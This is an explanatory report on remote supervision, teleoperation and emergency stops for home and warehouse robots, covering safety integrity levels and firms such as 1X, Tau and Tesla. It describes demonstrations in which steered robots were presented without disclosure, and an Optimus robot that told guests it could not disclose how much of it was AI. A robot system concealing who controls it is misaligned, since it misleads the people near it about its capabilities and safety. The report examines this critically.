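# Human supervision, remote control and remote stops in early autonomous robot deployments

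## What remote supervision of a robot consists of

Remote supervision of a robot means that a person at a distance watches the robot, answers its queries, steers it or stops it. Anyone who does this work is called a remote supervisor. The supervisor may be in another building or another country and may watch several robots on one screen. Companies that put robots into homes and warehouses use remote supervision because a robot policy, the learned model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, handles many tasks well but cannot do every task it encounters.

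Suppose a home robot is emptying a dishwasher and a large glass bowl gets stuck between two prongs of the rack. Nothing in the robot's training resembles this bowl in this rack, so its policy keeps making it pull at the same angle, and the bowl doesn't move.

The supervisor can put on a VR headset, take over the robot's arms and work the bowl free with her own hand movements, which the robot copies. This is teleoperation. In remote assistance, she leaves the robot in control and tells it to skip the bowl and carry on with the plates, or approves a plan that it proposes. In remote monitoring, she watches the camera picture and can stop the robot but not steer it. She might press the stop button when she sees a two-year-old walk into the kitchen and reach for the knives in the open rack.

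Published definitions for automated road vehicles divide the work in nearly the same way. The British standards body, BSI (2023), defines remote operation as monitoring, assistance and/or driving of vehicles from beyond line of sight. Its category of remote assistance excludes driving and any immediate safety-critical intervention. BSI counts watching the road in order to make such an intervention as remote driving, so a person who only watches a car and holds a stop button is a driver. For robots it is useful to separate watching from steering because they need different equipment. A stop needs a picture and a button, while steering needs a headset and a link with little latency (the delay between sending a signal and its arrival). The word "teleoperation" has no settled meaning. FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, repeats the car engineers'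 decision to avoid the word because the literature uses it inconsistently. In this report it means only direct control of the robot's movements.

One person may do all three jobs within a minute. She puts on the headset to free the bowl, then takes it off and goes back to watching. The job names describe what she is doing at a given moment, and the requirements for the connection and the robot change when she switches jobs.

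### Why learned policies need people

A conventional factory arm repeats a path that an engineer wrote, so the engineer knows where the arm will be at every moment. A learned policy instead generalises from examples, and no set of examples covers every combination of objects, light, clutter and people in a home. Unusual situations are individually rare but common in total. A robot that picks up 400 objects a day with a 99.5% success rate still fails twice a day on average, and somebody has to deal with those failures. The intervention rate is how often a person must help, measured per robot-hour or per task.

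Nobody can prove that the policy will behave correctly in situations it has not met. This problem is older than learned policies. In its guide to functional safety, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) observed that programmable systems are usually too complex for anyone to determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. A neural network is even harder to check, because it contains no code for a particular situation, such as a stuck bowl, that an engineer could read and correct. By contrast, engineers can work out completely how a simple system, such as a limit switch that cuts the power to a motor, will behave under every fault. Designers therefore often leave the policy unproven and surround it with a much simpler system that can stop the motors.

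The third reason is training data. While the supervisor frees the bowl by headset, the robot can record the camera images and her movements, which gives an example of exactly what the policy failed to do. The home-robot maker 1X offers its customers such sessions under the name Expert Mode. Rare failures and missing data should both become smaller problems for makers as policies improve. The missing proof is a more persistent problem, because a robot that fails once a month is no easier to verify than one that fails every hour.

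### Stops and the safe state

A robot is in a safe state when it no longer endangers anyone and can stay that way without further help. Standing still is often a safe state, but not if the robot is holding a glass bowl over a child, and a robot on two legs may fall when it loses power.

Engineers use safety functions to bring a machine to a safe state, and they build and assess each function to reduce a specified risk. In an IEC example, a blade rotates under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm, the safety function must cut power to the motor and apply the brake so that the blade stops within one second. A separate requirement sets how reliably the function must work, based on how severe an injury could be and how often people are exposed to the blade.

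An emergency stop is a stop that a person triggers to avert or reduce a hazard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard on the subject, requires that a single human action start it, that it work at all times and override everything else, and that it last until someone deliberately resets it. The reset must not restart the machine. Once someone presses the button, the machine must stop without further human action and without creating new hazards. ISO also requires a design that lets the person decide to press the button without weighing the consequences. The supervisor who sees the toddler should not have to work out first whether the robot will drop the bowl, because the designer should already have settled that.

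The robot's own safety sensors or controller trigger a protective stop, without a command from a person. In ABB's *Product manual* for its IRC5 robot controller, for example, the protective inputs receive signals from devices that detect a person's presence. Industrial robots now also need a normal stop for situations such as the end of a shift, and it must not accidentally release the load. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, one purpose of the normal stop is to keep people from using the emergency stop for routine halts.

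The standard IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories by how the motors stop, regardless of who gives the order. The robot maker Universal Robots explains them in its manual page *Stop Categories*. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt and then cuts the power; ABB's controller does this by braking with the motors and cutting the power after about a second. A category 2 stop also brings the robot to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

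If a robot is holding a bowl, a category 2 stop keeps its fingers closed, but the arm still has power and could move if the controller malfunctioned. A category 0 stop removes that danger by cutting power, but the hand may open unless the gripper holds without current. ISO permits only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, though it allows for auxiliary equipment, such as brakes, that has to keep working. This scheme is poorly suited to robots that need motor power to be harmless.

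### How rarely a safety function may fail

The usual measure is the safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to do its job. The hourly rates below come from Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)*. The last column, calculated from those rates, shows the most failures each level would permit in a fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night for a year (8.76 million hours).

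| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Fewer than one in | Limit for 1,000 robots in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | 88 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours | 9 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours | 0.9 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours | 0.09 |

A failure in the last column hurts someone only if a hazard arises before anybody notices that the function has stopped working.

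Machine builders also use ISO 13849 (ISO, 2023), which grades safety functions by the same hourly probability into five performance levels (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. The German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety (IFA, 2017) matches PL b and c to SIL 1, PL d to SIL 2 and PL e to SIL 3, and lists no SIL counterpart for PL a.

The 2025 edition of the robot standard suggests a default reliability level for each safety function in industrial robot applications. IBF Solutions lists PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop and PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop, and designers may depart from these if they carry out a fuller risk assessment. The defaults therefore allow the emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button, to fail more often than the protective stop, which a sensor triggers. The emergency stop can have the lower requirement because ISO allows it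 only as a complement to other protection.

Where no default applies, the designer derives the level from the risk. The three questions IFA describes are whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are often in the danger zone, and whether they could still get out of the way. A toddler in a kitchen is often in the danger zone and cannot be relied on to get out of the way. The designer can therefore only reduce the severity of the injury, by making the arm so light and slow that it causes bruises at worst.

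The defaults do not apply to that kitchen, because ISO's *Robotics*, the standard for industrial robots, covers warehouses but not household products. For robots that serve people at home, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) covers "mobile servant robots".

### Help that may fail and functions that may not

A delay matters much less for the stuck bowl than for the toddler. If the supervisor's advice about the bowl comes ten minutes late, the plates wait ten minutes, and if it never comes, the owner frees the bowl in the evening. With the toddler, a stop that comes ten minutes late is useless, and even two seconds may be too long.

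ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk. Remote assistance does not meet that definition, or should not. The vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman makes the same point about cars in AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*. Under the industry guideline discussed there, the vehicle stays fully responsible for its own safety, and frequent calls for help are a concern because of what they cost the company. In his view, the danger is a car that does not call when it should and drives on "confused without realizing it". Similarly, a kitchen robot might not detect that it is in trouble and pull harder until the glass breaks. Remote assistance offers no protection against this, because it begins only when the robot calls for help.

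Late help is harmless only if the robot can wait safely, and a robot that freezes while holding a pot over a lit hob cannot. Bad advice can also do damage. A supervisor looking at a picture several seconds old may tell the robot that the way is clear when it no longer is, so the robot has to keep checking for people whatever the supervisor says.

In teleoperation, the supervisor commands the robot's movements directly, so her mistakes immediately affect how the arms move, and a lost connection can leave the arms halfway through a movement. The robot needs protections that do not depend on her: limits on force, protective stops, and a heartbeat, which is a message sent at short, regular intervals. If the message does not arrive, the robot stops.

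Remote monitoring is a safety function if the maker relies on it to show that the robot is safe enough to be near children. The supervisor is then part of the safety system, which IEC describes as running from the sensor through the logic and communications to the motor, "including any critical actions of a human operator". If the robot would be safe enough with nobody watching, the supervisor is an extra precaution. DGITM (2024), a directorate of the French transport ministry, similarly says that where an automated road transport system relies on remote intervention to operate safely, the safety demonstration must include that intervention.

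Schneider Electric explains that the failure rates of all the parts in a safety function add up, and that the sum has to stay under the limit. Suppose that once every 1,000 hours a robot creates a hazard that only the supervisor can stop, and that she misses one in a hundred of these. One hazard then gets past her every 100,000 hours. On a rough comparison, that already uses up the whole allowance of SIL 1, leaving none for failures of the network or the motors.

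### From hazard to safe state

When safety does depend on a remote supervisor, every step between the hazard and the stop has to succeed. If the toddler walks in, a camera or another sensor has to detect the child, and an alert has to reach the supervisor and draw her attention to this robot. She has to decide to stop it, and her command has to cross the network. The motors then have to carry out the stop and leave the robot in a safe state, with the bowl still in its hand or somewhere it can do no harm. The delays add up, and if any step fails, the stop fails. At 250 mm per second, which IBF Solutions gives as the ceiling for an industrial robot's reduced-speed function, an arm travels a metre in four seconds.

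A protective stop leaves out the alert, the human decision and the network transmission in the middle of the chain. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work, describes a sensor that detects the unsafe condition and electronics that command the actuators to bring about the safe state. But such a sensor reacts only to what its designers foresaw, such as a body within a set distance, and may not detect the danger when a child at arm's length picks up a knife. A person would understand that danger at a glance, but if nothing alerts her, the chain does not start until she is looking at the right robot at the right moment.

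## Who watches and steers robots in homes and warehouses

Companies that send robots into homes differ widely in when, if ever, they connect a person to the robot. 1X connects a person to its robots by appointment. Tau Robotics, a start-up that cleans homes in San Francisco, keeps a person connected for as long as its robot is in the house. Gatsby, a competitor in the same city, says it connects nobody.

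### NEO's expert by appointment

NEO, 1X's humanoid, has a soft body, moves slowly and costs $20,000, or $499 a month. 1X (2026) reported that customers took up its whole first-year production capacity, over 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch on October 28, 2025. When the company began full-scale production in Hayward, California, in April 2026, it sent the robots to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, and it planned the first customer shipments for 2026. OODAloop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* gives the end of the year as the date. 1X announced its rules for remote help before any customer had a robot, so they describe how the company intends the service to run.

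1X offers remote help for its NEO home robot through a service called Expert Mode. When NEO doesn't know a complex task, a 1X expert can supervise it remotely at scheduled times and help it learn, according to the offer quoted by denysvitali, a news aggregator's contributor, in *1X Announces NEO Home Robot with AI Learning Capabilities for 2026 Delivery*. The expert is a 1X employee with a VR headset and access to the robot's body and cameras (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*). 1X was already hiring for this work at the launch. The technology blog entropytown (2025) found adverts on the company's careers page for a "Robot Operator" who would run robots "as the technology scales, in customer homes".

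According to remio's *Inside the 1X NEO Robot*, an operator cannot take control of NEO without the owner's approval or steer it into no-go zones that the owner sets, and 1X can blur people in the picture so that the operator doesn't see them. NEO also has light rings at its ears, which 1X describes as real-time visual feedback. Humanoid.guide's *1X NEO humanoid guide* explains that they signal attention and battery level. Someone standing next to the robot also needs to know whether a policy or an employee is moving its hand. Crowe (2025), in *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid*, asks 1X to be open about this.

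Expert Mode sessions are teleoperated by appointment, and by 1X's description, nobody at the company watches the household between them. If a toddler reaches for a knife when no session is booked, the response depends on the robot's own sensors and the adults in the house. 1X says NEO's onboard computer runs perception and safety-critical functions without heavy cloud computing. A robot without a remote supervisor needs that capability, but a fast onboard computer is only the hardware for a safety function.

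The owner can also supervise the robot remotely. The companion app for 1X's NEO allows remote check-ins and teleoperation, and owners can pilot the robot by phone or VR headset, according to Humanoid.guide. An owner knows her home and family better than any employee does. But she may be on a train with an unreliable phone connection, and 1X can't count on her to intervene because she isn't on duty.

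It is unclear how often NEO will need an expert. Merritt reports that it did none of the tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it at its launch in October 2025, and that it sometimes falls over. 1X has updated the software since, but according to OODAloop, the company has not specified which functions will work fully autonomously. The number of experts 1X needs will depend on how often owners use them. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, 1X would need 250 experts working 40 hours a week on sessions alone, more than the 200 or so people it employed at its factory in April.

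### Tau Robotics keeps an operator on every visit

Tau's cleaning robot is 1.32 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg, according to Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, which relays a Reuters report. Staff deliver it to the home and collect it afterwards. The service started in late July 2026 as an invitation-only pilot open to 1,000 households, at $30 an hour. By November Tau was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots, or $100 for a single visit, and had completed a couple hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026).

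PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that the operator is a background-checked employee who works in Tau's San Francisco building. KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* adds that one operator controls the robot throughout the visit and sees live pictures from cameras on its head and both wrists. Tau has disabled the microphones, so the operator can talk to customers through a speaker but cannot hear them.

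Accounts differ on how much the operator does. According to Tau's terms, quoted in The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), "A person is controlling it." Tau's chief executive, Alexander Koch, told KTVU that a human operator and AI control each robot jointly. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* describes technicians who supervise the AI and step in when it gets stuck.

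Most of this disagreement disappears when the work is sorted by task. Software helps with balance and motor control while the operator steers. Koch told CBS News that the robot doesn't know how to walk upstairs or where to vacuum, and that people mostly direct this. For making beds and folding laundry, Newsroom America says, the operator performs the motions and sensors transmit them for the robot to copy. Newsit says the dishwasher, toilet and bathtub also need the operator. The exceptions are vacuuming and mopping, which Tau's co-founder Cornelia Weinzierl said in November the robot could already do without human help. The same operator therefore monitors the robot remotely throughout, teleoperating it to make the bed and, if Weinzierl is right, only watching while it mops. Humanoid.guide's *Tau Robotics offers humanoid home cleaning at $30 an hour* points out that the reporting doesn't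 establish how much of a cleaning the robot completes alone or how often the operator intervenes.

Tau relies on the operator for safety as well as cleaning, so safety also depends on her headset and the network connecting her to the robot. Koch said the technicians watch to keep people and robots from getting too close to each other, and can put a robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. Ken Goldberg, who researches robotics at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS News that these robots are heavy, can fall over, and may thrash around and hit someone as they try to get up. "You wouldn't want this thing anywhere near a child or a baby," he said.

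One of those parts has already failed in a customer's home. MIT Technology Review's reporter booked a cleaning without at first disclosing that they were a journalist. The robot struggled on the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. A stall is fairly harmless on a level floor but less clearly so on stairs, where the robot depends most on its operator. Weinzierl's explanation leaves unclear whether the operator could still see the robot and put it into safety mode while the equipment was down.

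Besides the operator, Tau's terms require an adult to stay home for the whole visit, and anyone present can end it at any time. That adult is next to the robot and doesn't need a network connection to intervene, but the rules make her job harder than necessary. The operator has no sound, so she cannot shout to them. She also loses the $30 if she ends the visit, unless Tau decides to refund it. Ending a visit differs from pressing an emergency stop, but ISO's principle that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing one would be a good one here too.

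Outsiders might also connect to the robots. Tau builds its own cameras, claws and onboard computer, and Koch told CBS News that the networking is Tau's own too. That would give an intruder fewer ways in, but it doesn't settle whether the robot's body, which comes from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, is secure. In the week that Tau launched, PYMNTS reports, the US Federal Communications Commission barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots because of unpatched security vulnerabilities. Robots already in the country are allowed to keep working.

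Koch told CBS News that he expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, if the robots reach "a higher level of self-sufficiency", in CBS News's paraphrase. PYMNTS writes that Tau has no stated plan to do so, but Koch's statement is better evidence of what the company intends, though it is an estimate. He also wants to reach 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027. With one operator per robot, that would take at least 1,000 operator-hours a week, or 25 full-time people, and twice as many if every visit uses two robots. This creates pressure to let one person supervise several robots.

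The record so far is too short to show whether the robots are safe. Two hundred one-hour cleanings add up to about 200 robot-hours. A hazard that arises on average once in 1,000 hours would have had less than a one-in-five chance of occurring in that time.

### Homes without a remote operator, and robots that bring one along

Gatsby launched its cleaning service in San Francisco in May 2026 at $150 a visit and says that the robot works with no live operator. If that is accurate, no remote supervisor can catch a hazard, and the robot must rely entirely on its own safety functions. A company that calls its service "hands-off" has an interest in the claim, and a customer in the next room has no easy way to check it. Goldberg doubts that the technology is ready for either company's approach. He told ABC7, a local television station, that picking up objects off the floor is still a challenge for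 robots.

Other companies put the person next to the robot. X Square Robot reportedly runs its robots alongside human cleaners in Chinese homes for roughly $7, according to The Gadgeteer. AGIBOT, one of China's largest humanoid makers, rents out humanoids through its platform Sharebot for as little as 3,500 yuan (about $517) a day, including shipping and a human operator. Customers placed over 5,500 orders in the first three months, mostly for company galas, shop promotions and livestreams, according to PYMNTS. An operator beside the robot can see the whole room, hear a shout and respond without network delay, but the company has to pay a salary and travel expenses for each robot.

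### Warehouses and factories

Warehouses have had robots for years. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reports that Amazon has deployed over a million robots in its facilities, and that Staples Canada replaced conveyors with robots in its largest fulfilment centre, which handles nearly half of the company's national online orders. Remote assistance matters most for robots that could handle varied tasks, move freely around a building and work alongside people, which Epoch AI distinguishes from robots programmed for one task in a controlled environment.

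Humanoids belong to the freer kind, and it is hard to say how many of them do useful work. The bank Barclays estimates, according to CBS News, that companies deployed 15,000 humanoids in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings such as manufacturing and warehousing. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 are installed but that the number working is in the low thousands, and says that buyers got most of the others for entertainment. The totals are similar, but the two accounts of how the robots are used conflict unless many of the robots Barclays counts as industrial are in trials or idle.

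Agility Robotics has the longest commercial record in humanoids, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), but its filing lists only three robots at its flagship customer. The filing also lists nine committed facilities, of which customers have confirmed one. The company went public on Nasdaq on November 5. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from selling robots. A related party has ordered 1,000 robots for $300 million, with shipping due in 2027.

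Three robots running day and night operate for a combined total of about 26,000 hours a year. They would need almost four years to reach 100,000 hours, the period in which a SIL 1 safety function may fail dangerously no more than once. A warehouse with so few robots therefore cannot show from experience that its supervision is safe enough. Its engineers have to show this by analysing the parts of the safety function, as they do for other machines.

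Crowe describes factories and warehouses as structured places with repeatable tasks, and homes as the opposite. An employer can also train the people who work near a robot and require them to stay out of an area marked on the floor. A company cannot impose such rules on small children in a home. A trained co-worker is often the quickest supervisor available because she can walk over and press the stop button. But if she picks up a dropped box and the robot carries on, her help may never appear in a remote operator's log. An intervention rate from a warehouse is therefore informative only if it also counts help given on the floor.

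For the home robots, the claims about autonomy compare as follows.

| Company | Robot | Human job | Stated autonomy | Who states it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1X | NEO | Teleoperation by appointment; the owner may also steer | Basic at first, growing over time | 1X, in a summary by denysvitali |
| 1X | NEO, in the Wall Street Journal's test | Teleoperation | None of the tasks | Merritt |
| Tau Robotics | Humanoid on a Unitree body | Teleoperation and remote monitoring for the whole visit | "Cannot do everything on its own"; people choose where it vacuums | Koch, to CBS News |
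| Tau Robotics | The same, in November 2026 | The same | Vacuums and mops without human help | Weinzierl, in a summary by Newsroom America |
| Gatsby | Humanoid | No live operator | Fully autonomous | Gatsby, according to PYMNTS |

The Wall Street Journal's test produced the only result here that comes from outside the companies, and it is the least flattering. Videos of robots may be a poor substitute for such tests, because viewers often cannot tell whether a person is steering.

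### The operator's movements as training data

Tau says its operators also produce training data. Its website says the video is "not a byproduct of the cleaning. It is the training data." Tau also logs depth and spatial data, the robot's own readings and every motion command the operator sends.

The robot learns a policy from these recordings by imitation. At each moment it stores its sensor readings o and the operator's command a. Training then adjusts the policy π so that its output π(o) comes as close as possible to a. The simplest version minimizes the sum of the squared differences (π(o) − a)² over all recorded moments. 1X says it trained the networks in its NEO Gamma model to predict teleoperated actions directly from raw sensor data. If a robot stores thirty such pairs a second, one hour of cleaning yields 108,000 of them. But they all come from one home, so a company needs data from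 many homes as well as many hours of it. Newsit reports an example Weinzierl gave of what more data does. Early in training, Tau's robot vacuumed without much strategy and could miss spots behind or under tables and chairs.

Robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year on real-world training data, according to Ali Ansari, chief executive of the data company Micro1, whom PYMNTS cites. One reason is that simulators still model the physics of grasping poorly. Tau told its customers that recording is why it can charge $30. An average hour of human cleaning in San Francisco costs $85, according to figures from the consumer site Angi that Newsit cites, so the footage covers part of the operator's wage. Crowe, who calls teleoperation "both a business model and an autonomy pipeline", wants 1X to take the same approach.

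Collecting training data can conflict with keeping people safe. The data should contain clean, complete demonstrations, but an operator may have to stop the robot six times and leave a bed unmade to keep anyone from coming close to injury. An operator whose employer counts finished tasks has a reason to carry on when she should stop.

The timing of a takeover raises the same problem. If the policy starts to pull too hard on the glass bowl, the safe choice is to take over at once. Waiting a little may teach the policy more, since a correction is most useful when it starts from a mistake that the policy really makes. Koch told CBS News that Tau is "still pushing the limits of what it can do", which describes a company that is looking for mistakes in the same rooms where customers have to stand. The remark is a normal one to make about a new product, though, and is not evidence that Tau's operators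 delay takeovers.

The operator's attention is also limited. While she records a good demonstration at the dishwasher, she watches the rack and her own hands through the robot's cameras, so she can't see a child coming in from the side. Stops are also rare in the data. Two seconds of stopping in an hour are only 60 of the 108,000 pairs, so a policy that learns from the plain sum above will become good at dishes long before it learns when to keep still. Engineers can give such moments more weight, but this doesn't happen automatically.

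In other ways, recording helps safety. Tau keeps service records for seven years, including what went wrong on each visit. From its command logs, it could also work out how much of each hour the operator spent steering and how often she intervened, which outsiders don't know. Tau could use these figures to test Koch's date for phasing out technicians, and they would be a better test than the robot's skill at chores. A robot that can mop a floor without help may still need someone to stop it near a child.

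1X (2026) said in January that the speed at which human operators can collect data had held humanoids back, and claimed that its new World Model gets around this limit. The model generates a video of what the robot should do next, and a second model translates that video into movements. 1X says this lets its robot NEO attempt unfamiliar tasks and collect its own data. In a demonstration video, NEO opens a sliding door, irons a shirt and brushes a person's hair, but the video does not show how often it fails at these tasks. If the claim holds up, 1X will have less need for operators to teach its robots, and companies that still employ operators to watch robots will have to justify the expense by supervision alone, without counting the value of training data.

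Sources differ on whether NEO's owners can withhold data. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a statement that they "can always opt out" of helping to improve the robot. According to remio, however, 1X's chief executive Bernt Børnich has said explicitly that buying or subscribing to NEO means agreeing to share data. Tau makes recording a condition of the visit.

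### Rooms that the supervisor cannot check

Privacy rules also limit what a remote supervisor can see. NEO's no-go zones keep the operator out. Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer opts in, and the customer can mark any other room, area or object as off-limits. Tau gives these limits to the operator as instructions before the visit, so they hold only if the operator follows them. A no-go zone can make a home safer, for instance by keeping a 35 kg robot away from a glass cabinet. But an operator vacuuming outside an off-limits bedroom can't look inside first to check whether a child is asleep or about to run out.

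Blurring people to protect their privacy can also hide details the operator needs. If 1X blurs only faces, the operator can still see a child next to the knife rack, but perhaps not that the child is frightened. If 1X blurs the whole person, as remio also describes, the operator may have to guess what the person's hands are doing. The software has to recognise a person before it can blur them, so an operator who learns to assume that a sharp picture means an empty room will be wrong whenever the software misses someone. Tau leaves faces unblurred in its recordings, which gives the family less privacy but makes it easier for an operator to judge whether someone is about to step in front of the robot.

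A rule limits Tau's live feed to operator stations inside its own building. This keeps strangers from watching the visit, but it also means that nobody outside the building can take over when the equipment inside overheats. The adult at home is then the only supervisor left and the only person who can open the bedroom door.

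## Demonstrations in which people steer the robot

Tau tells customers in its terms that a person controls the robot. People who watch a demonstration know only what the company chooses to tell them about operators, and Tesla has twice left its audience unsure what role operators played.

### Optimus at the Burbank party

On October 10, 2024, Tesla invited investors, analysts and fans to a film studio in Burbank, California, to see its planned robotaxi. A group of its Optimus humanoids walked in and danced, then poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors with the guests. According to *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report carried by the Los Angeles Times, this was the first time people outside Tesla could interact with the robots directly. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told the crowd that Optimus would be able to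 babysit children, walk the dog and mow the lawn, but he didn't mention remote operators.

When guests questioned the robots, one answered, "Today, I am assisted by a human. I am not yet fully autonomous," according to Business Standard's *How Tesla's robots delivered drinks and smiles, but were 'not machines'*. Another guest asked how much of the robot was AI, and it replied that it couldn't disclose that, Xataka On reports. Robert Scoble, who attended, wrote that an engineer had told him AI controlled the robots' walking.

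Bloomberg's unnamed sources gave the same account a few days later. Tesla employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' interactions with guests, while the robots walked without outside control. Musk had asked for Optimus only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to get the software ready. On October 16 the Optimus engineer Milan Kovac acknowledged on X that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024). The next day Tesla posted a video of Optimus walking around one of its buildings and claimed that it could explore unfamiliar spaces and avoid people by itself.

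Kovac's phrase "to some extent" does not specify how many operators there were, which gestures they controlled or whether they also spoke for the robots. Gene Munster, a growth-company investor, said he had been "fooled". It was Tesla's second such episode that year. Musk had earlier posted a video of Optimus folding laundry, and Fortune (2024) reports that close observers noticed a person, almost out of frame, teleoperating the robot.

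### The fall in Miami

In December 2025, at a Tesla event in Miami called Autonomy Visualized, an Optimus robot that was handing out water bottles raised both hands toward its head and fell over backward. The gesture looked like someone taking off a VR headset, and many people who saw the video online concluded that the robot was copying an operator who had just removed hers.

The evidence for remote control is the gesture and Tesla's history. Notebookcheck considers a remote operator likely but mentions that others explained the fall as a glitch. Accounts also differ on whether the gesture came first. In Notebookcheck's version it tipped the bottles over, whereas Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) writes in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that the robot knocked them off and then raised its hands. In that case the movement might have been a failed attempt to regain balance. The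 policy could also have learned the gesture in training, because Tesla has trained its robots with workers in VR headsets, and a recording that ran a few seconds too long would include the worker taking the headset off. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility means the gesture alone doesn't prove that someone was controlling the robot.

Tesla did not immediately respond to Quiroz-Gutierrez's request for comment. Musk's denials were about other appearances. He had said in October that an Optimus in a martial arts video was "AI, not tele-operated", and that nobody controlled the one at a film premiere.

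If the online viewers are right, a heartbeat, a common protection, would not have prevented the fall. It stops the robot when the connection fails, but here the connection would have been working, and the robot would have been copying an operator who had already stopped controlling it. A teleoperation system therefore also has to detect when the operator stops, for example with a sensor in the headset or a grip that she must keep squeezed.

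### What a steered demonstration is evidence of

Robot makers defend teleoperation as a normal stage of development. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that 1X calls it a short-term plan on the way to full autonomy, and that Unitree tells customers most tasks will need it at first so that the robots can learn. Even Figure, the Californian company that now claims autonomy most prominently, trained the first version of its Helix policy on about 500 hours of teleoperated demonstrations, according to Tech Times' *Figure AI's Helix-02 Robots Complete Full 8-Hour Autonomous Shifts* (2026).

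The makers can also argue that teleoperation shows what the hardware can do. Adam Jonas, an analyst at the bank Morgan Stanley, described the Burbank event this way, as a demonstration of "degrees of freedom and agility". Such demonstrations help separate the limits of the robot's body from those of its policy. If a skilled operator can't fold a shirt with the robot's hands, a better policy may not manage it either. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk cited hands, along with durability and AI, when he set late 2027 as the new target for customer deliveries.

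Both arguments are sound, but a steered demonstration still isn't evidence about the policy. Guests in Burbank stood close enough to the robots for a high five. If an operator steered the arm, the operator judged its distance from the guest's face. A parent who watched this and then heard Musk talk about babysitting had learned nothing about how the software would behave near a child. The evening counted slightly against the software, since Tesla used operators because the software wasn't ready. The demonstration was better evidence about the safety of teleoperation, which matters to a company that plans to sell it, as 1X does with Expert Mode.

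The defence works best when the company tells people who is steering. During the Wall Street Journal's test of NEO, a voice explained that an operator in another room was in control. Unitree was similarly open about a video of November 27, 2026, described in UA.NEWS's *Unitree Robotics' Chinese humanoid robot, the Embodied Avatar V3.0 Guardian*. In the video, operators wearing sensor straps and gloves make humanoids punch, somersault and box with a person in an inflatable bear suit. Unitree called this real-time teleoperation in its post.

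Unitree advertises an end-to-end latency of 80 milliseconds and a synchronisation rate of 99.8%, but these come from different modes. The 80-millisecond mode reaches 99.5% synchronisation, and the 99.8% mode has a latency of about 100 milliseconds. Unitree hasn't disclosed how it measured either figure. It also advises people to stay at least two to three metres from the robots, which would be hard in most kitchens.

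### How makers label their videos

Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) counts how often makers tell viewers whether a robot is working by itself. On October 28, 2026, the site checked ten videos from six makers, looking for such a statement in the video or on the maker's page.

| Statement about autonomy | Videos | Makers |
|---|---|---|
| Says the robot is autonomous | 3 | Figure |
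| Labels part of the video | 1 | AGIBOT |
| None | 5 | Boston Dynamics (3), Unitree, UBTECH |
| Not checked, because there were no captions to read | 1 | 1X |

None of the ten videos indicates when a person is steering. The sample is small, though. Figure and Boston Dynamics made six of the videos, and none are from Tesla.

Such a count can miss labels, as the unchecked 1X entry shows. When NEO launched in October 2025, the video reviewer Marques Brownlee pointed out that 1X had labelled two scenes in which the robot worked by itself, opening the door and putting away dishes. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, replied that text overlays mark everything the AI does in the video. The labels were therefore in the video, but the text of 1X's post on X, which has had 69 million impressions, contains none.

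Unitree labels only some of its videos. It marked one in September 2026 as "Fully Autonomous" but didn't say whether its H2-X robot was acting autonomously in the October launch post, which had 14.7 million impressions. A missing label doesn't prove that someone is steering, because an unlabelled somersault may come from a policy, a rehearsed routine or an operator. Token Runner cautions that a label reflects what the maker states, not what the robot did.

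### Partial help

A maker can also truthfully say that the policy made every movement even when people gave the robot a good deal of help. According to Tech Times, Figure's Helix has one network that interprets the scene and decides what to do next, seven to nine times a second, and another that turns those decisions into joint commands 200 times a second. A person can take over the first network's job while the second moves the arms.

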